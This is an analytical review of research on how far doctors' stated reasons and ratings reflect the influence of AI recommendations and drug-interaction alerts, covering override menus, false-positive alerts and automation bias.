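A doctor who prescribes the dose an AI system recommended may write "in line with my own assessment". One who prescribes something else may write "AI suggestion noted, not relied on". Both notes describe how much the advice changed the doctor's mind, which other records can rarely confirm. Researchers can test such claims by measuring how much advice moves doctors and asking them how much they think it did. Two studies from Imperial College London come close to this by comparing intensive-care doctors' opinions of an AI system's explanations with the doses the doctors chose and with where they looked.

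### Doses with and without advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. The doctors read the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour. Experts don't agree on the correct doses in sepsis, so the researchers could measure how doses changed but not whether they improved.

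After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, a dose from an AI system, or the AI dose with an explanation. The explanation listed the five features that most influenced how the system matched the patient to a group of similar patients. Different doctors saw different information about the same patient, so the researchers could compare their doses.

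| What the doctor saw besides the record | Average difference in fluid dose | Average difference in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI dose | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

The differences are measured against the doses prescribed by doctors who saw only the record. They were statistically significant when doctors were shown the AI dose, with or without an explanation, but not when they were shown other doctors' doses. The researchers counted a difference in either direction as positive, and two groups of doctors rarely prescribe identical doses, so these averages would be above zero even if everyone had ignored the advice. The 90 ml/h figure therefore probably overstates how much the AI system changed the doctors' doses.

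Adding an explanation made no detectable difference to the doses. The doctors took about 83 seconds per patient both with the record alone and with an explained AI dose.

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.22 and senior doctors 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how close a doctor's doses came to the explained AI doses. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

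The doctors' ratings look more accurate for the group as a whole. On average, they said the explanations weren't much use, and the explanations didn't change their doses. If the explanations influenced hardly anyone, there was little influence for individual ratings to reflect. But the average change could also be zero because the explanations raised some doctors' doses and lowered others'. The doctors didn't all respond alike to the additional information. When it pointed to a higher dose than they usually gave, their doses varied more than they did without it.

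A more serious problem with the test of individual doctors is that none of them prescribed before seeing the advice, so a dose close to the AI system's may not reflect its influence. Suppose one doctor would have given nearly the recommended dose anyway, while another had a much more different dose in mind and an explanation persuades them to move halfway towards the recommendation. If only the second doctor rates the explanation as useful, both ratings are accurate, but in this analysis they would look like evidence that doctors don't know what influences them.

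### What the doctors looked at

For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded each doctor's chosen dose before showing the advice. Nineteen intensive-care doctors, with an average of 3.6 years' experience in the specialty, each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they examined a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, then told a nurse, played by a researcher, what to give. A large screen by the bed then showed an AI dose with four explanations, and the doctors confirmed or changed their prescriptions. The researchers had invented the AI recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerously high or low.

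The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one spot, as a sign of attention. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a statistically significant difference. The doctors evidently noticed that something was wrong, and they rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice.

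They don't seem to have relied on the explanations to do so. Each explanation attracted an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the additional attention to the recommendation itself. That may be slightly overstated, since four explanations with 19 more fixations each would account for 76 of the 258 additional fixations. The researchers accept that their sample was too small to detect a difference of this size. The explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them closely would not have shown a doctor that the advice was unsafe.

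Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall. Their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how often they had looked at each type, so a doctor might have rated a chart of important features very useful after barely glancing at it.

This is weaker evidence against the doctors' self-knowledge than it sounds. Some of the explanations were mostly graphical and others were mostly text, and people need fewer fixations to understand a chart than a paragraph. People also look for longer at things that confuse them. The researchers also calculated how much the advice influenced each dose and found no strong relationship with the number of fixations. If gaze doesn't show how much the advice influenced a doctor, a mismatch between her rating and her gaze doesn't show that she misjudged that influence.

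### What a usefulness rating measures

Neither article reports asking doctors how far the AI system had changed their doses. The doctors were asked whether the explanations were useful, but their answers don't show how much the advice influenced them. Some doctors in the 2023 study commented that the features in the explanations made no physiological sense. A doctor who rejected a dose for that reason might still rate the explanation as highly useful, because it had shown her that the system was unreliable. Another doctor might find the explanation useless and adopt the dose anyway because she trusts the system.

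The ratings were also crude. Each doctor gave a single score for explanations she had seen with several patients, so she could not report that an explanation persuaded her about one patient but seemed irrelevant to the next. A written reason has an advantage here because it concerns one decision.

Small samples make the missing correlations harder to interpret. If each doctor counts once, the smallest correlation that a study of *n* doctors has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

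*r* = tanh(2.8 / √(*n* − 3))

That gives 0.30 for the 86 doctors in the 2023 study and 0.60 for the 19 in the eye-tracking study. The 2023 study would probably have detected a moderate relationship, but the eye-tracking study could easily have missed one.

The two studies give good reason not to use a doctor's praise for an explanation as a measure of its effect on her prescribing. They don't show whether doctors can say how much advice influenced them.

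### Physicians who followed false labels

A doctor's opinion of the AI system itself might be a better guide to how far she follows it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

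The labels were false, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. The average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

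The physicians also rated the reliability of the classification, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those who thought it unreliable treated the two groups just as differently as those who thought it reliable. General attitudes to AI did not predict how far physicians followed the labels either, and enthusiasm for AI had not predicted how close the Imperial doctors came to the recommended doses. So a physician who says she doesn't much trust the system may still have followed it as closely as her colleagues did. However, the physicians gave their ratings after the last patient, so some may have followed the labels at first and lost confidence in them later. A low rating from them would accurately reflect their view by the end.

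The physicians had seen the evidence against the labels, but their own choices had distorted it. At the average treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only about 14 of the others:

30 × (0.893 × 0.7 + 0.107 × 0.2) ≈ 19.4

30 × (0.557 × 0.7 + 0.443 × 0.2) ≈ 14.4

The whole difference comes from withholding an effective drug more often from the second group. A physician could honestly write "in my experience the sensitive patients do better" and cite this as independent support for the label, though it happened only because she had followed the label. To learn that the label was false, she would have had to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other.

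In a second experiment, 118 other physicians used a drug that had no effect. In both the "highly sensitive" and less sensitive groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero. The more often physicians had given the drug to the less sensitive group, the more effective they thought it was for those patients (*r* = 0.57).

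In practice, physicians know much more about their patients than a label. Vinas and colleagues didn't tell the physicians in their experiments how the system worked or whether anyone had tested it, and they accept that the physicians probably assumed it had been tested. Relying on a validated classification rather than on a few dozen outcomes would often be sensible. The researchers also didn't ask the physicians whether the labels had influenced them, and many might have readily said yes.

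### Naming the more influential source

Outside medicine, some studies suggest that people know something about what they relied on. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly named these as their most useful source, whether or not the AI system was right. They tended to report using the system's explanations if they trusted it more and the documents if they trusted it less.

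These answers are consistent with each other, but people can give consistent answers about themselves that are wrong. A trial of the task offers some support for the answers. Several people who were asked to think aloud concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the task to make participants consider it. But Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people opened the sources linked from an AI system's answers only 22–28% of the time. People may value evidence highly and still not look at it when that takes an extra click.

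A study of online shopping has a better design for comparing perceived with actual influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 Americans consider four products they might buy for a friend. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order. They rated the product after each step, so the researchers could measure how far each source moved them. Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful each had been to their decision.

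Participants ranked the more influential source higher in 67.4% of cases for willingness to buy and 66.2% for attitude to the product. These figures may overstate their self-knowledge, because they ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases. Together with the error rates that Wang and colleagues report, this implies the following split for willingness to buy.

| Participant's ranking | Summary moved them more | Reviews moved them more |
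|---|---|---|
| Summary more helpful | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Reviews more helpful | 27.8% | 56.6% |

The reviews were the stronger influence in 61.4% of cases, so someone with no insight who always answered "the reviews" would have been right that often, only six percentage points less than the participants.

Even this small advantage is uncertain, because it depends on how the researchers counted ties. Many people didn't change their rating after reading a source, and if neither source changed a person's rating, the two tied. If ties count as correct answers, always naming the reviews could be right up to 72% of the time, which is better than the participants did. The article's statement that the summary had the larger influence in about 27–28% of cases suggests a similar figure, although it is hard to reconcile with the other percentages.

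The participants had some insight, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have moved them more, with correlations of about 0.22 to 0.25 in size. These results are compatible because, in a dry city, someone who forecasts rain on a few days may know something about the weather and still be right no more often than someone who always forecasts sunshine.

The errors were also mostly in one direction. According to the table, participants ranked the reviews higher in 92% of the cases where the reviews had influenced them more, but ranked the summary higher in only 28% of the cases where it had. One participant explained, "I listen to people over AI." People who hold such a policy may assume they followed it, much as pilots who believed in cross-checking remembered cross-checks. Doctors have a similar stock answer, "my clinical judgment", which most would give whether or not the machine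 had influenced them.

Participants ranked the sources by helpfulness rather than influence, so this study shares a weakness with the Imperial ones. A shopper could say that a summary had put her off a camera and still think the reviews had helped her more. Participants may therefore have underestimated the AI's influence by less than the results suggest.

### Noticing the influence and moving anyway

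Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked directly about influence. They had 240 Americans with investing experience rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers assigned the chatbot a ranking to argue for, regardless of the participant's own. For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as job, income and age, without changing the recommendation or the facts about the companies.

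Of the participants who received tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The recipients also reported more influence on their decision, an average of 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46. The researchers separately varied whether the chatbot's writing style matched the participant's personality. Matching the style had no clear effect on rankings, and participants didn't report more influence. At the group level, then, participants reported more influence when the chatbot had influenced them more.

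Noticing the influence evidently didn't stop it. The researchers also detected no difference in how correct, intelligent or trustworthy participants found the chatbot. A doctor could likewise sincerely report a low opinion of an AI system that had changed her decision.

The participants may not have noticed the influence as it happened. They answered the question after making their second ranking, and during the conversation the screen had shown their first ranking beside the chatbot's. Participants who remembered both could compare them with their second ranking and infer, as an onlooker could, that they had moved towards the chatbot. A doctor who sees an AI dose before settling on her own has no earlier figure to compare with her final one. Rahman and colleagues also compare group averages, which don't show that the individuals who felt most influenced also moved most.

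Other results suggest that people's sense of how much they were influenced only loosely matches how far they moved. People who began further from the chatbot's ranking moved further towards it (*r* = 0.40), but they did not report significantly more influence (*r* = 0.12). Some of that movement is arithmetic, since a person who already agrees with the chatbot can't move any closer, and people who began further away did not close a larger share of the gap. They also thought the chatbot's ranking was less correct. A doctor in their position could sincerely write that she disagreed with the recommendation, even though her final dose was closer to it than the dose she first intended.

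## Whether reasons for overriding drug alerts match the patient record

When a doctor overrides a drug alert and selects "Will monitor as recommended", others can check the patient's chart to see whether she ordered the blood test in time. Slight and colleagues checked a sample of these overrides in Boston and found that most of the promised tests were missing. A test can be missing for several reasons, only some of which involve a doctor who didn't think.

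### Checking the reasons of frequent overriders

The Boston software checked each new prescription against the patient's medication list and about 5,000 drug interaction rules. If the new drug was likely to cause serious injury when taken with one already on the list, an alert named the interaction and often recommended what to do. When choosing a reason for overriding the alert, the doctor could also order any follow-up test the interaction required, so a doctor who planned to monitor the patient didn't have to remember to order the test later.

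The hospitals had already removed many unhelpful alerts to reduce alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts begin to overlook important ones. Prescribers still overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts in three years. Slight and colleagues sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, for a total of 496. These prescribers are the most likely to have clicked carelessly, so the results may look worse than they would for a typical doctor.

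A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 338 of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. A pharmacist then read the charts for the 338. A physician independently read 80 of those charts and largely agreed with her.

| Recorded reason | Overrides checked | Chart fitted the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
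| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60.0%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (87.5%) had a possible reason |

Slight and colleagues report that prescribers carried out the "desired action" in 63.3% of the 338 cases. This overstates how often prescribers kept their promises, because the totals add up only if the 63.3% includes the blank "other" entries, which contained no promise. When prescribers gave one of the two promises as their reason, the chart matched it in 64 of 156 cases (41%).

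The recorded reason also seems to have affected which overrides counted as appropriate. The researchers sent every override marked "already tolerated" or "other" to the chart review, and all of them were among the 338. Nearly all of the 158 inappropriate overrides therefore came from prescribers who had said they would monitor the patient or adjust a dose. Nobody checked whether they did so, although their patients were in more danger.

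### What "already tolerated" means

The abstract of the Boston study reports more unsupported uses of one reason than the results do. According to the abstract, prescribers reported 78 times that a patient had already taken both drugs "despite no evidence to confirm this". But 78 is the total number of times prescribers chose that reason. In the results, 63 of those cases met the study's criterion, leaving 15 that did not, or 3% of the sample. The discussion says only that "some" prescribers made the claim without support, which fits the lower figure.

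A drug taken regularly builds up in the body. After five half-lives, the time the criterion required for the newer drug, it has reached about 97% of its eventual level:

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.97

A patient who meets the criterion has therefore taken the newer drug long enough for an interaction to appear. But "tolerated" means that the patient was well during that time, which the criterion doesn't establish. The published criterion also doesn't specify that the five half-lives had to pass before the alert, though the override reason makes sense only if they did.

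Still, prescribers' statements about the past matched the charts about twice as often as their promises to monitor. This is partly because a statement about the past requires no further work. A doctor who clicks "already tolerated" without checking the chart will be right if the patient has been on both drugs, while "will monitor" will usually be wrong unless someone orders the test.

### Why a promised test might be missing

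The obvious explanation for a missing test is that the doctor was in a hurry and chose a responsible-sounding option to close the alert. But she may also have thought about the interaction and chosen the promise to monitor because the menu didn't include her real reason, like the doctor in the warfarin case who was worried about an allergy.

If she changed her plan or forgot it, the reason was accurate when she gave it. The patient might have stopped the antibiotic the next day because of a rash, making the test unnecessary. Or she might have meant to order the test after the appointment but been called to another patient.

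Doctors who forgot to order tests should order some of them late, whereas doctors who never meant to monitor should mostly not order them at all. A changed plan should often leave a trace in the record, such as a cancelled prescription. Slight and colleagues counted only whether the prescriber ordered the test by the deadline, so their figures can't separate these explanations. Doctors could order a test from the alert itself, which makes forgetting a less convincing explanation, at least where the software offered the right test.

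More experienced prescribers weren't more reliable. Staff physicians carried out the intended action in 67 of 143 cases, nurses in 49 of 59 and medical assistants in 33 of 34. Perhaps staff physicians were busier, or more willing to judge a recommended test unnecessary. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the reasons each group chose, and a group that mostly chose "already tolerated" would do well without having to order anything.

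Some of the 43 completed promises may mean little too. Patients on warfarin have regular clotting tests whatever else they take, so a test within three weeks could have been routine. Suppose 20% of the 121 patients would have had the right test anyway, and let *p* be the share of the remaining promises that led to one. Then:

0.355 = 0.20 + 0.80*p*, so *p* ≈ 0.19

On that assumption, fewer than one in five of the remaining promises led to a test. To replace the assumed 20% with a real figure, researchers would need to know how often doctors order the same tests for similar patients without having promised to.

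In newer systems, doctors still commonly give a promise of action as their reason for overriding an alert. In the kidney-disease trial, doctors overrode 742 alerts, and for 661 of them the reason they chose was that they intended to repeat the blood-pressure measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. Samal and colleagues also let doctors postpone the alert by clicking "Remind me next visit". In 18 of the 182 postponements, the doctor had clicked it more than once.

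### Blank boxes

Prescribers in the Boston sample chose "other" 98 times. The software prompted them to type an explanation, but they did so only 18 times. For 70 of the 80 blank entries, the reviewer found a possible reason in the patient's notes. A blank explanation is therefore weak evidence that the prescriber didn't think about the interaction.

Finding a possible reason in the chart isn't evidence that the prescriber had it in mind, because a reviewer who searches a long chart for a reason will often find one anyway. Slight and colleagues don't report how often reviewers would have found a possible reason in the charts for other overrides. If that rate were also close to 87.5%, the blank entries would be no different from the others.

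In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had been prescribed both drugs together before. The prescribers could have picked "already tolerated", and would often have been right, but they chose "other" and typed nothing. This suggests that many were not reading the menu closely.

The 18 who typed something mostly gave reasons that the menu lacked. Six said another clinician had recommended the drug, four said the patient no longer took one of the two drugs, and three said they had already told the patient not to take the two together. Two more were gradually withdrawing one of the drugs. The sample is tiny, but these comments contain facts that a later reader could check and use.

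Requiring a reason does not ensure that prescribers give one. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six American hospitals for military veterans. The system had no menu of reasons, and prescribers had to type one to override any alert it classed as critical. For 53% of those overrides, the record contained no reason. The researchers suspect that prescribers got around the requirement by pressing the space bar or the Enter key, which the software accepted as an answer.

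Two pharmacists rated whether the reasons would help a colleague who had to approve the prescription. They counted a reason as useful if it showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had acted to reduce the risk. Only 20% of the critical overrides had such a reason, or about 43% of those with any reason. "Patient has been taking combination" did not count unless the prescriber added that the patient had come to no harm. The pharmacists did not have the patients' charts, so they could judge the explanations but not the decisions themselves. They also disagreed substantially about usefulness at first, which suggests that it is hard to tell from a short comment what a doctor knew.

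The veterans' system could also attach a comment to the wrong alert. If an ordering session set off several alerts and at least one was critical, the software asked for a single comment and stored it with all of them. A doctor might type "INR checked today" (a clotting test) about warfarin, and the same comment would appear beside an unrelated potassium warning. Someone reading the potassium record would think she had overridden that warning for a reason that made no sense, but she had not given a reason for it.

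The share of overrides with no reason given varies widely between hospitals. Prescribers in the two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The share was 13% at the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. These differences probably depend more on whether the software let prescribers skip the reason than on how carefully they thought.

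### What the menus allow people to say

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the menus of override reasons for interaction alerts from ten American healthcare organisations and found 177 different reasons. Seven organisations offered between three and nine reasons, while one offered 100. No type of reason was available at all ten, and only half the organisations offered a version of "will monitor", the most common type of reason overall.

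How often a reason appears in the combined data is a poor guide to how doctors think. One organisation, which required a reason for every override, supplied about two-thirds of the two million reasons, so its 16-item menu strongly affected which reasons were most common.

About half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. A doctor who was alerted that two drugs might interact could choose "Patient is NOT Pregnant" or "Clearance wrong due to wrong ht/length". Many organisations used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed only one list. Doctors chose irrelevant reasons for 84,911 overrides, about 4% of those with a reason.

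These choices are the clearest sign in the data that people sometimes click without reading. The true rate of careless clicking must be higher than 4%, since someone who picks at random from a menu will often choose a plausible reason. If half the options were irrelevant, random clicking would on average produce one relevant choice for every irrelevant one, and a reader would notice only the irrelevant ones. Wright and colleagues also suspect that many people pick whatever is at the top of the list, which would regularly produce reasons that look sensible.

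A shorter menu should help people find an accurate reason, but it won't necessarily make them give one. Two of the organisations had optional three-item menus. Doctors gave a reason for 82% of overrides at one and 8% at the other.

Some reasons implied that someone else would deal with the problem. A prescriber could choose "Deferred to Pharmacist", but the system didn't necessarily tell the pharmacist. Similarly, a doctor could select a reason that promised monitoring, but at nearly all the organisations this only recorded her intention, and she had to leave the alert and order the test separately. Wright and colleagues point out that this makes the test easier to omit. Forgetting is therefore a better explanation for missing tests in these systems than in the Boston system that Slight and colleagues studied.

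In 2023, override menus still included reasons that did not fit the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) analysed 101,492 drug allergy alerts from that year. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The most common reason, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which is worded for drug interaction alerts. The next, at 29.1%, was "Chart Review: No Action". Both phrases were on the menus Wright and colleagues collected from 2016.

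A doctor who chose "Interaction noted" for an allergy alert may have meant that she had seen the warning and would be careful, but she could just as easily have chosen it without knowing which warning she had seen. Patients had an average of 11.1 alerts each, and prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost as often as they overrode the rest. Alert fatigue could explain this, but it could also be that most of the recorded allergies were wrong or trivial, since the most frequently recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea.

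### A correct override without a good reason

Researchers often judge overrides by whether they were clinically appropriate, which is easier to assess than why the doctor made them. But a doctor can override an alert appropriately and still record a false reason or no reason at all.

In an extreme example from a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, prescribers overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a dose change because of a patient's kidney function, according to the trade publication EHRIntelligence. Reviewers judged only 12.5% of the alerts appropriate and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have done as well as her colleagues, so her record of appropriate overrides would not show whether she had checked any patient's kidney function.

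Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, looked more closely at one reason, "Inaccurate warning". Intensive-care staff could override an alert without explanation or pick one of up to six reasons. They picked "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and even the resident who used it most picked it for only 39% of his or her overrides, so people seem to have chosen it deliberately.

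The researchers compared 93 of these overrides with the patients' charts. The override was appropriate for 40 of 48 allergy alerts, often because the patient had since taken the drug without harm. It was appropriate for 21 of 30 dose alerts and none of the 15 interaction alerts.

How badly the last result reflects on the doctors depends on what "inaccurate" means. Rehr and colleagues counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the interaction, however rare. Under that rule, an interaction alert is hardly ever inaccurate. But most of the 15 concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and intensive-care patients are closely observed, so a doctor might have used "inaccurate" to mean that the warning made no difference there. The menu had better options for that, such as "Will monitor" and "Benefit outweighs risk", but the software didn't let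 doctors who picked a reason add a comment to explain it.

Doctors often overrode allergy alerts because they had correctly recognised that an allergy on the patient's list was wrong or out of date. Yet staff corrected only one of the 48 entries while the patient was in intensive care, so the next doctor would presumably get the same false alert.

### Comments that exposed faulty alerts

Typed comments have sometimes been right when the software was wrong. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston group that Slight and colleagues studied, a student researcher noticed by chance that some override comments were angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then investigated whether the complaints had merit (*Cranky comments*, 2018). The comments responded to general alerts about patients' care, such as reminders to prescribe a drug or order a test, not to the standard interaction warnings.

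One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't taking one. A doctor replied, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it in a separate class that the alert didn't check. Another alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Doctors objected that their patients were using cyclosporine eye drops, which don't require the tests. A third alert warned of missing potassium results whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged sample) instead of a number. After the hospital corrected that alert, it fell from 977 appearances a week to 474.

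Aaron and colleagues sampled up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules with at least ten comments, then checked them against patients' charts and the logic of the rules. They found that 62 rules were broken and 13 needed improvement. They also listed words and punctuation that suggested annoyance and ranked the rules by how often these appeared in each rule's comments. Sixteen of the top 20 rules were broken or needed improvement, compared with the 12 or 13 expected in a random selection of 20.

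A comment like "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" is much better evidence of thought than a menu choice. The doctor had to know what the alert recommended and compare it with the patient's medication, and her objection that the patient was already taking a beta blocker would justify the override. She also had little reason to invent it, since her tone wouldn't impress anyone. She would probably have responded differently if the patient had not been taking a beta blocker, though the comment can't prove it.

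The study doesn't show that most comments are accurate, because the researchers classed a rule as broken if they confirmed one fault, regardless of the other comments. They also excluded rules with fewer than ten comments. Doctors who complain are probably those with something specific to complain about, so their comments are a poor guide to what colleagues who didn't comment were thinking.

Doctors wrote some of these comments as if to someone who could fix the problem, but nobody had been reading them systematically. The hospital group now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, used a large language model to summarise override comments for the same purpose. Some alerts still have design faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025)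 describes a suicide-risk alert that relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission.

### Replacing the text box with a menu

Pharmacists need to understand why a doctor overrode an alert, and a menu of reasons may serve them better than free text. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared two override forms in a simulation with 20 prescribers. The original form had a text box. The new one had a menu of reasons, along with different timing and navigation. With the new form, prescribers gave a median of three more reasons that were clinically appropriate, and they rated it as more efficient. Five had trouble finding the new form at first, and three thought they couldn't override the alert.

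The designers wrote the reasons, so almost any reason a prescriber chose would sound appropriate. The result therefore doesn't mean that prescribers thought more carefully or reported their thinking more accurately. A prescriber who would have typed "ok" might now click "Will monitor" without any change in what she knew or planned. The pharmacist would get a clearer message but perhaps a less truthful one, since typing "ok" doesn't promise that anyone will monitor the patient.

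A menu of reasons is still useful if the pharmacist checks the reason chosen. A short comment with a fact about the patient is better evidence of a doctor's reasoning, but these systems rarely get one. Free-text fields collect gibberish such as "Gjgfh" as well as relevant comments such as "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", and gibberish was more common in the Saudi hospitals.

### No record of why doctors accept alerts

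In the Boston data, prescribers didn't override 9,883 of the 24,849 alerts. They weren't asked why, and Slight and colleagues didn't examine whether they were right to comply. Grizzle and colleagues had no data on how often an alert led a doctor to cancel an order. Much research on override reasons therefore leaves out the decisions in which doctors followed the software's advice.

Some of those decisions must have been mistakes. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all high-severity, and found that 17.3% had incorrect or unsupported content. The assessment lists 22 alerts that wrongly advised against low-dose aspirin for patients with reduced kidney function. A doctor who followed one could leave a patient without protection against a heart attack. The record would show the cancelled order, but not whether the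 doctor had weighed the risk or simply trusted the alert.

An experiment on prescribing confirms that people make this kind of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, but incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. Participants acted on false alerts and also missed 28.7% more errors when the software gave no warning of them than when they had no software.

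Asking for reasons only when a doctor overrides an alert will miss a false alert that everyone obeys, because nobody will write the kind of angry comment that exposed the faulty carvedilol rule. Hospitals still have understandable reasons for asking only about overrides. The purposes Wright and colleagues list include protecting the prescriber if a patient comes to harm, reassuring the pharmacist, discouraging weak overrides and finding bad alerts. None of these seems necessary when a doctor follows the recommendation.

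An override also doesn't always mean that the doctor disagreed with the alert. Wright and colleagues found 11,969 overrides with reasons such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug". These doctors agreed that the patient shouldn't take both drugs and meant to stop the older one. Some systems didn't let them do that from the alert, so they had to override it and stop the older drug separately.

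A form can ask clinicians for an assessment whether they follow or override an alert. At Stanford Hospital, an AI system scored patients' risk of deterioration, and a score above 65 prompted doctors and nurses to meet, assess the patient and record what they thought. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* describes 778 typed entries from the pilot, including "Low blood pressure, O₂ requirement". A reader can check such findings against the chart, and they come from staff who took the alert seriously as well as from any who doubted it. But the form asked for the reasons for the patient's deterioration, which presupposes that the system was right. A team in a hurry could look for a finding that explained the score, and would usually find one in a patient ill enough to be in hospital.

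## Whether a reason is the writer's own when the advice comes with an explanation

Most drug alerts name a danger and leave the doctor to come up with her own reason for following or overriding them. A newer AI system may also explain its recommendation, which gives her a reason she can repeat. Suppose a system reads a chest X-ray and suggests pneumonia because there is a white patch in the right lung and the patient has a fever. The doctor accepts this and writes "White patch in right lung plus fever, fits pneumonia." Such a specific comment about a drug alert would be fairly good evidence that she had thought about the patient, but here it may show only that she read the explanation.

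A clinician whose written reason repeats the system's explanation may have copied it without looking at the X-ray. She may have suspected bronchitis, then read the explanation and found it persuasive. Or she may have looked for the patch it described, found it, ruled out other causes and borrowed the system's wording because it was accurate. If she checked, she would have decided differently had the patch not been there, whereas if she only copied, her own assessment made no difference. Persuasion is harder to classify because she did weigh something, but it may have been how sensible the explanation sounded rather than whether it was true of this patient.

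*Towards Responsible Medical Diagnostics Recommendation Systems* (2022) warns that an automatic rationalisation might shorten a physician's thinking, and suggests giving her relevant information without anticipating her reasoning. It also cites the view that physicians will reject systems whose results they can't account for. Both concerns are hard to satisfy at once, because an explanation that helps a physician account for her decision also saves her from working out her own account.

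Experiments on explanations mostly measure decisions rather than written reasons. They are still relevant, because people who check explanations properly shouldn't follow wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation.

### Medical students who read an explanation

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each, for 3,855 decisions in all. For each case, students divided 100% probability among five possible answers, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided it again. The advice was right 73% of the time, and about half the students also got a short explanation with it. Accuracy was the probability a student gave to the correct answer.

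When the advice was right, the explanation raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%. These are changes of 6.3 and 4.9 percentage points, but Khanna and colleagues give 4.3 and 4.6 in an undated draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*. The draft also reports an overall gain of 3.2 points, which its own figures don't produce:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9

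The figures in the 2025 version give about 3.3, so they are probably better. Each effect has the same direction in both versions.

Students answered before they saw the advice, so the researchers could separate those who started with the right answer from those who did not.

| Student's first answer | AI advice | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
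| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
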